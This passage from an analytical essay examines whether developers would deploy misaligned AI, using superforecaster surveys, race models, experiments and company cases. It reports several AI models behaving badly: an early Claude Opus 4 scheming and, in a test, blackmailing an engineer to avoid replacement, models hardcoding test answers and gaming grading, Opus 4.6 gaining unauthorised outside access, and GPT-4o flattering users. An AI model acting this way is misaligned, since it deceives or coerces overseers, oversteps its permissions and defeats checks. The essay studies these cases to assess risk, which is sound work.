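*Superforecasters* are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered the questions separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another. Other superforecasters joined in, and everyone had a final chance to update their answers in May 2023.

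Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column below shows what his own total of 5.1% becomes if we replace only his figure for that row's premise with the superforecasters' final one.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, Sept. 2022 (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) | Carlsmith's total with this change |
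|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that there would be strong incentives to build agents, but much less confident that deployed agents would do great damage. Using their figure for incentives raises his overall probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 5.8%, using their figure for damage (premise 4) lowers it to 2.0%, and using both gives 2.2%. Anyone who saw only their figure for incentives would have thought they were more worried than Carlsmith.

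The superforecasters were more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith. Multiplying their medians for the first three premises gives 42%, twice his 21%. Including premise 4 lowers their product to 10% and his to 14%, and most of the remaining difference comes from premise 5. So their low estimate of existential risk depends less on premise 4 than on their belief that even a trillion-dollar failure would probably not lead to permanent disempowerment.

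Putting one forecaster's estimate into another's chain gives only a rough result, because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. The superforecasters thought premise 3 was more likely than Carlsmith did, and the extra worlds they counted under it may be milder ones. Out of 100 worlds where people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to, Carlsmith's figures imply that 40 satisfy premise 3 and that 26 of those 40 also satisfy premise 4. If the superforecasters had agreed about those 26 worlds but counted 58 under premise 3, they would have given premise 4 about 45%. They gave it 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, so this effect could explain at most about half of the gap.

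The individual answers from 2022 show even more clearly than the medians that forecasters could be confident of the incentives without expecting damage. Two superforecasters were 100% sure of the incentives but gave premise 4 only 1% and 0.001%. Across all 21 forecasters, the rank correlation between the two premises is about −0.35, so those who were surest of the incentives tended, if anything, to expect less damage, though the group is small enough for this to be chance. The ten AI experts had a slightly higher median for incentives than the other eleven forecasters, but a lower median for premise 4 (13.5%, compared with 40%).

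### What the 25% could mean

Premise 4 covers deployment, the response to warnings and the scale of the damage, so a low figure may reflect doubt about any of the three. The superforecaster who gave 0.001% was certain of premises 2 and 3, so they can't have been relying on alignment being easy. They may still have doubted any of the three parts of premise 4, and they are one of four forecasters who declined to make their reviews public.

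The deadline may matter too, since all six premises are about what happens by 2070. A forecaster who expects APS systems in the 2060s may think that leaves too little time for $1 trillion of damage. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. Their overall figure for the six premises was 1%, or slightly more assuming APS systems become possible by 2070. The later deadline probably explains some of the difference, but the questions also differ in other ways. For example, the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was half as likely as APS systems by then.

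The same 25% can also reflect different kinds of uncertainty. One forecaster might put the chance of great damage at 5% if developers are cautious and 85% if they are reckless, and think there is a three-quarters chance that they will be cautious. The weighted average is 25%. Another forecaster might give 25% however developers behave. After seeing how companies respond to one serious warning sign, the first forecaster should change the estimate a great deal, while the second has no reason to. Nanda's separate variable for warning shots would distinguish the two.

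Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that when a risk depends on a chain of uncertain steps, one low probability is enough to make the final risk low, and that intuition handles this badly. Bates therefore models the uncertainty in each step explicitly, and finds that much more of the probability falls on low-risk outcomes. This approach would suit a premise about deployment, because a low probability that developers will be incautious could be enough to make the final risk low. But someone would still have to estimate that probability, since the model can't provide it.

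Multiplying the superforecasters' final medians for the premises gives a risk of about 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. In 2022 the product was higher than the median overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. The two figures don't generally match, because a forecaster who gives the median estimate for one premise may give an extreme one for another. Forecasters can also fall into the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment added a question asking whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave them a different answer from estimating the risk directly.

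### How much weight to give the forecasts

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards the superforecasters'. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, which is a fair reason to discount their 40% for that premise but not their 25% for premise 4.

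In a comment on Carlsmith's post, a participant in a different exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, doubted that most superforecasters there had engaged with the arguments in any depth, and said their own group had done "barely any arguing". This criticism doesn't directly apply to Good Judgment's forecasters, because they answered a detailed survey about one report and 17 of the original 21 made their reviews public.

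Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions with results on five tests of AI ability. The median forecast was roughly right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI guessed that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

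In this small example, forecasters expected more caution from AI companies than the companies showed. If superforecasters made the same mistake about deployment, their 25% estimate is too low. But publishing a test score is much less risky than releasing a system that has failed a safety test, so the example can't show how large any such mistake would be.

A bigger problem is that all of these probabilities date from 2023 or earlier, before companies were selling AI agents on a large scale. Someone's forecast for premise 4 can still be right even if their forecast for premise 1 is outdated, because premise 4 assumes that APS systems are possible. But someone who thought APS systems were decades away had to guess what companies, laws and customers would be like by then, and much of that guesswork would be unnecessary today.

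More recent surveys show that researchers can ask such questions repeatedly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat top human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. That forecast concerns capability and is little evidence of what companies will choose to release.

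A survey could separate demand from use by asking what share of large companies will pay for agents that act without approval for each step, and how often a developer will release an agent within six months of its own testers reporting signs of misalignment. If forecasters answered both questions every year, researchers could check the answers against what developers did. A separate question about releases after tests that found no such signs would cover developers whose systems had deceived them.

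## Models and experiments on the choice to deploy

We can study the choice to deploy by taking demand as given and asking what else the choice depends on. Suppose a developer has built an agent that customers already want. Releasing it is worth *B* to the developer if the agent is aligned, and costs the developer *L* if it isn't. If *p* is the chance of misalignment, a developer that weighs only its own expected gains and losses will release the agent when

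(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*,

or in other words when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). This simplifies the earlier formula based on Carlsmith's deployment chapter by leaving out any gain from a misaligned system.

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 100, the developer accepts up to about a 9% chance of misalignment. If *L* is instead the loss to society as a whole, say 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%. When the chance of misalignment is between those limits, the developer expects to gain from releasing the agent even though society as a whole expects to lose.

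Demand affects the inequality only through *B*. If customers become willing to pay twice as much, *B* rises to 20 and the developer's limit rises from 9% to about 17%. The developer would then go ahead with the release even if a test result raised *p* from 5% to 15%, which would have stopped it under the old limit.

### Many developers, each with its own opinion

The earlier calculation for 20 developers works for any number. If each of *N* developers independently releases a dangerous system with probability *q*, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With ten developers and a *q* of 5%, this is about 40%.

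The developers don't have to be selfish for this to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. All want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one thinks the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead. Bostrom et al. call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because the decision effectively belongs to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action.

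In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is a bad idea, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one agent does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. As the group grows, the highest estimate gets further above the true value, even though the average estimate usually gets closer to it.

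Agents who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it, without talking to one another, by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. If the true values of projects also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a collective action problem that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it, but they doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations, and suggest simpler remedies such as a majority vote. An AI developer could at least ask why its rivals have kept similar systems off the market.

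These figures depend on the errors being independent. If ten developers all rely on the same safety test and always reach the same verdict, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system falls from 40% to 5%. But when the test is wrong, all ten release a dangerous system, so the average number of dangerous releases doesn't change.

Shared errors are worse if they all go in the same direction. Suppose that in the example with a true value of −1, the systems deceive their developers and so raise every estimate by 1. Each developer then has a 50% chance of approving a release, and the chance that at least one of five does is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues assume that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, so their model doesn't cover this kind of deception. They also assume that the project is equally valuable whoever carries it out, which is false if some developers are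 better at alignment than others.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" concedes that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway, and many now think this did good. Successes like this may be more memorable than failures. People in the past may also have been too deferential for other reasons, and the curse may have partly made up for it.

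### A race in which winning means deploying

In the discussion so far, no developer's choice has changed what another stands to gain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a competition between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

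Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capability. The percentages below come from putting sample numbers into their formulas. The maximum capability is 2, so a large lead in capability can outweigh everything a rival gains by abandoning safety.

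| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams makes disaster more likely, and greater enmity usually does too. Surprisingly, so does more information. A leading team that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, but teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins. Some of these effects reverse under other parameter values. For example, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

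Like Grace's three games, this model has no separate decision to deploy. The winning team's AI either works or causes a disaster as soon as it is built, so the only decision about safety comes before the AI exists.

### What if a rival will deploy anyway?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the release itself. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI, and the game ends when one of them does. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize *B* if the system is aligned, and both players lose *D* if it isn't. Deploying also costs the winner *I*. The expected payoffs are:

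- for deploying first, (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *D* − *I*
- for coming second, −*p* × *D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which one a player prefers. If *p* is 50% and *I* is 10, a player would rather deploy first than come second whenever the prize is above 20, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment is profitable on average only if the prize is above 120 when *D* is 100, or above 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, for preferring to deploy and for profiting from it, the "suicide region". Inside it, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and a worse disaster makes the region larger.

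Tan contrasts the race to deploy AI with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait. In the race, a player who waits suffers the disaster anyway, because the other player deploys.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. According to Tan's summary, Abraham and colleagues find that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint becomes stable, when the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the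 difference to timing, since the players in the RAND report choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it.

With a small addition to Tan's payoffs, the choice depends heavily on what the rival will do. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if you wait, and suppose that you gain and lose nothing if neither side deploys. Take a prize of 100 and a loss of 100 in a disaster, with *p* and *I* as before. Deploying is worth −10 on average and waiting is worth −50 × *r*, so you should deploy only if *r* is above 20%. If the loss is 1,000, deploying is worth −460 and waiting −500 × *r*, so you should deploy only if *r* is above 92%. A larger loss does deter you, unless you are nearly certain that the rival will deploy.

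Waiting can make sense even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually, as long as it delays the rival's release. Suppose that safety research during the delay lowers *p* from 50% to 40%. With a disaster valued at −1,000, waiting is now worth −400, which is better than −460.

Tan also argues that smaller AI disasters won't deter anyone, because the winner would still take everything. That follows if people learn from the accident only that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. But a warning sign can also raise *p*, which doesn't cancel out. If *p* rises from 50% to 90%, the prize a player needs to want to go first rises from 20 to 100. So even under Tan's assumptions, evidence that a system is probably misaligned gives its owner some reason to hold back, because the owner wins no prize if the system is misaligned.

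Concern about safety can encourage deployment when a player trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose a player puts the chance of misalignment at 40% for its own system and 50% for its rival's, and counts a disaster as a loss of 100. Going first then lowers its expected loss from disaster by 10, which fully offsets the downside of deploying, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth almost nothing. Carlsmith mentions developers who similarly release systems that fail their own safety standards because they expect their competitors' systems to be worse.

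Other researchers disagree about which game the race resembles. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, disputes the comparison and has sliders for readers to set their own probability of doom. The sliders are sensible because the payoffs determine what kind of game it is.

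The number of competitors can also change the incentives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but they keep racing. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

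Their model leaves more room for restraint than Tan's. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. This could also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to keep up. Limiting resources doesn't always help, because when there are few firms, giving each of them more may allow them to spend more on safety.

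### What people choose in a race game

The models show what would be rational under certain assumptions, but not whether people behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race game online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

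Players competed in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

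Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted before collecting data, players were no more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not help predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The 90% risk was for someone who chose Unsafe in every round, so we can't conclude that people ignored a risk that large. Taking a smaller risk could pay well. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and your rival always chooses Safe. If you do the same, you tie and earn 59 units. If you choose Unsafe just once, you win the race with a 10% chance of a setback, and you earn about 99 units on average. A fairly careful player might well take that chance.

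The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players followed their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the worry that one developer's recklessness spreads to others, although the analysis can't show that the rival's choice was the cause. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the result was barely significant. It wasn't significant in a similar analysis that ignored players' opening moves.

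The experiment also allows a rare comparison between a model's predictions and human choices. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players tend to copy more successful strategies. With its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe choices about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. Real players responded far less to the change from 60% to 90% risk. The researchers got a better match by assuming that players learn much more noisily, but they chose those settings to fit the experimental results.

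In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and recorded 60 sequences of play for each. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. Most of the models also kept to a few patterns of play, while the humans varied much more.

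Pham and colleagues also checked how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 17% of those about expected payoffs. Telling the model a different story about the same game changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. They didn't report the comprehension check for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game. For now, such simulations are poor evidence about what human executives would choose.

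Policy exercises use more realistic situations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario from RAND's series of "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them in working out what it means. The exercise is closer to how governments make decisions, but responding to a crisis is different from deciding whether to release a product.

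Players in both versions of the race game know the exact risk and get no warning sign before they choose, so they never have to interpret an ambiguous test result. A setback hurts only the winner, so players never have to weigh their own profit against harm to others. The winner also does not separately decide whether to release anything. An experiment on deployment could give players a finished product and a test result that is sometimes wrong, then vary how much they would earn by releasing the product and how much of any loss would fall on others.

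### Why competition doesn't always ruin safety

Carlsmith's point that drug companies compete to be first without a collapse in safety applies to all of these models. He contrasts such models with "the concrete mess of social and political reality". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that coordination and the commercial benefits of reliability can change the result.

The models help show how the licensing and liability rules discussed earlier could protect people. Licensing adds a decision about release after a developer wins the race and before its system affects the public. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no such decision. Liability raises *L* in the inequality for a single developer. Tan finds that a large enough private liability eliminates the suicide region, as does sharing enough of the prize with the loser.

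Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability should still deter a developer, because it can't know in advance whether a failure would be small enough for courts to keep functioning. However, a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer at the start of this section has only 100 to lose, it will accept a 9% chance of misalignment even if a court could order it to pay 10,000. Requiring approval before release avoids this problem, but it depends on the regulator being able to recognise a dangerous system that has done well in its tests.

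## What companies have done about agents and about releases

Companies have sold AI agents for long enough that there is now fairly clear evidence of what they build. The evidence of what they do when a finished system looks doubtful is patchier, partly because most of it comes from the companies themselves.

### Demand for agents

Grace's 2022 scenario, in which most demand was for tools without agency, hasn't come about. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. These figures imply that a given amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at it.

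Capacity measures supply, so the 4.6 figure doesn't show that agents are using all those chips. But chips are expensive, and companies are unlikely to keep buying them at this rate unless they expect customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year.

AI companies' use of their own agents is more direct evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write a sensible line of code. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That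 estimate calls for more caution, because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it and people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, keeps the word "leads" in quotation marks.

Even so, an agent that leads a piece of research chooses the steps as well as carrying them out, which is what Grace said buyers of agents would pay for. Her economic reason for expecting goal-directed systems has held up well. Carlsmith's 80% probability of strong incentives now looks too low, and reviewer Thorstad's 20% looks much too low, although both figures were for systems more capable than most of those on sale.

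AI companies are unusual customers, however. They understand the product, they can often check code by running it, and a bug in an experiment may set them back only an afternoon, so they have less reason to hesitate than a hospital does.

### Do buyers want open-ended agents?

Grace also thought buyers might want agents that behave predictably and stay within limits. Distinguishing long tasks from open-ended ones helps to test this. A coding agent might spend all day moving a program to a new language, but its user can describe the task in a sentence and check the result against the old program. An agent told to make the company richer has no clear stopping point and many more ways to pursue its goal.

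Much of the work in the figures above is bounded. Even Anthropic, which uses agents more heavily than almost anyone, limits them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes reviews of proposed code changes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, and automatic filters that block some actions. These precautions take time and computing power beyond what the agents themselves use. This fits Grace's comparison with employers who prefer staff who follow the rules.

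*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, which differ in how much control they give users. Chat assistants mostly wait for the user's next message, whereas agents that operate a web browser give the user few chances to intervene once a task has started. Someone booking a flight presumably doesn't want to approve every click.

Limits can also weaken without anybody asking for an open-ended agent. Anthropic says in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer who used to produce 100 lines a day now has to review 4,500. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean more than nine lines a minute without a break, so the engineer would probably rely on automatic tests and the agent's own summary for much of the code. Limits also sometimes fail.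 Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the problems Anthropic disclosed in August included an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

So far, therefore, customers want agents that do a lot of work on tasks people have chosen, and they accept limits on those agents until the limits become a nuisance. This demand is enough to support the premise about incentives, but it shows little about what a company does when one of its agents looks untrustworthy.

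### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI (2025) described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well in automatic tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. It launched the new version, and later said that this had been the wrong call.

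The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of flattery, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that was keeping sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore helped produce the flaw and then appeared in the trial as a reason to release the update. A company in this position can't treat demand as independent evidence that its product is sound.

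OpenAI said afterwards that it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence came from impressions rather than measurements. The mistake had been fairly easy to undo because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the flattery was obvious within days, and GPT-4o did not resist being replaced. The case is good evidence of how managers treat a vague warning, but weak evidence of what would happen with a system that hid its faults or could act to protect itself.

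### An evaluator who advised against release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found high rates of scheming and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally. In a few tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and the attempts would probably have failed in practice.

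Anthropic didn't release that version. According to the system card that Anthropic published with the finished model, staff had seen similar behaviour and traced much of it to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions. After further training, they judged the model about as deceptive as other companies' models, and Anthropic released it.

The evaluator's advice was therefore consistent with what happened, but Anthropic decided for itself whether the problem had gone away. Anthropic also reported in its system card that it had put the finished model through a fictional test, in which Opus 4 was given company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options. On Carlsmith's definition,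 whether the model was *practically* misaligned depends on whether it would meet a similar situation in use, which nobody could know for certain before release.

A fuller public assessment came five months after the launch. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the report's argument as it applied to Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). During the review, when customers had already been using Opus 4 for months, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a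 model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

### Known flaws, released anyway

Companies also release models with faults that they know about and don't expect to remove entirely. These faults count as misalignment rather than incompetence. The most common is specification gaming, or satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might write the expected answers into the code. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) studies this in released models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and notes many publicised examples since late 2024.

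Commercial pressure helps somewhat, because customers dislike software that cheats. The system card for Opus 4 reported about two-thirds less of this kind of answer-writing in that model than in the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This supports Carlsmith's expectation that companies will struggle to sell products that plainly don't do what they should. But this pressure works best on faults customers can see. Nishimura-Gasparian also warns that training on tasks a model can game may reinforce misaligned behaviour and cause it to spread elsewhere.

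One of the main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low, so the company's case doesn't depend on its models being fully aligned. The report also raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support "very low".

Carlsmith's deployment chapter discusses at length why anyone would knowingly use a misaligned system. On this evidence, the people in charge usually do so because they want to sell the product and believe that the flaw is mild or that any damage will be small enough to contain. They don't have to be indifferent to the distant future, as Bob is, or willing to die for a discovery, as a scientist might be.

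A sceptic can fairly reply that every product has flaws, and that a company that sells a car with a rattling door wouldn't necessarily sell one without brakes. Thorstad's example of an agent that cares slightly too much about green tea illustrates a similar point. Companies haven't shown that they would release a system they believed would try to seize power, but known misalignment alone hasn't been enough to stop a release. Avoiding a dangerous release therefore depends heavily on whether developers can tell mild misalignment from severe misalignment.

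Sometimes a company had records of a problem before a release, but nobody had read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a security test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month and found the incident only in August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 records and missed the incident. The company then searched about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

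Anthropic's managers can't have knowingly ignored that incident when they released the model. But the evidence was in the company's files, so missing it wasn't entirely bad luck.

*the perilous state of frontier ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case where the test itself failed. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. METR couldn't produce the measurement, and OpenAI released the model without it. Google went ahead with Gemini 4 Argon in October after finding that the model had, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading. Google also had a more reassuring result, that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to.

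### Models held back

Companies have also shown restraint, but mostly over misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei counts the delay among several choices that were costly to the company and good for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

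A larger announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came on November 30, 2026. In it, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build it, and in particular on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". This is very close to a separate premise about deployment, and Amodei makes deployment decisions himself.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mostly describes a delay in training the next model. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same announcement included a separate pause on general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more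 capable.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, since a company that delays training may lose part of its lead while smaller-scale research continues.

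Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that caution raises share prices, because it was one morning's trading in a new stock, amid rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some buyers may also have concluded that a company able to delay had a comfortable lead. If caution did reliably raise share prices, the race models in the last section would be too pessimistic, because companies would sometimes gain by holding back.

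The pause on releases is the clearest recent case of a leading developer holding back models that customers would probably buy. It is only indirect evidence about misalignment. A misuse filter is meant to stop people getting help with, say, a biological weapon, and a model that gives such help may be doing what its user asked. A company that withholds a model because of misuse risk might still release one that its testers suspected of having bad goals.

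Companies may find the risk of misuse easier to act on than signs of misalignment. A tester can show that a model finds software flaws by having it find some. If criminals use the model, the damage may come within days and be traceable to the company. A sign of bad goals is more ambiguous, and the developer can usually respond with more training, after which the sign may disappear whether or not the goals have changed. In the cases described here, fears about misuse kept finished models off the market, while signs of misalignment led to retraining, as with Opus 4, or to withdrawal after release, as with GPT-4o. Too few decisions are public to say whether this is a general pattern.

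It also matters whether a company is required to hold back or can choose to. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation quoted by Mowshowitz, complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic used that flexibility to slow down in November, but the policy, as Calvin describes it, would not prevent the company from later using it to speed up. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but no public decision has yet tested that promise.

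### How good are the warning signs?

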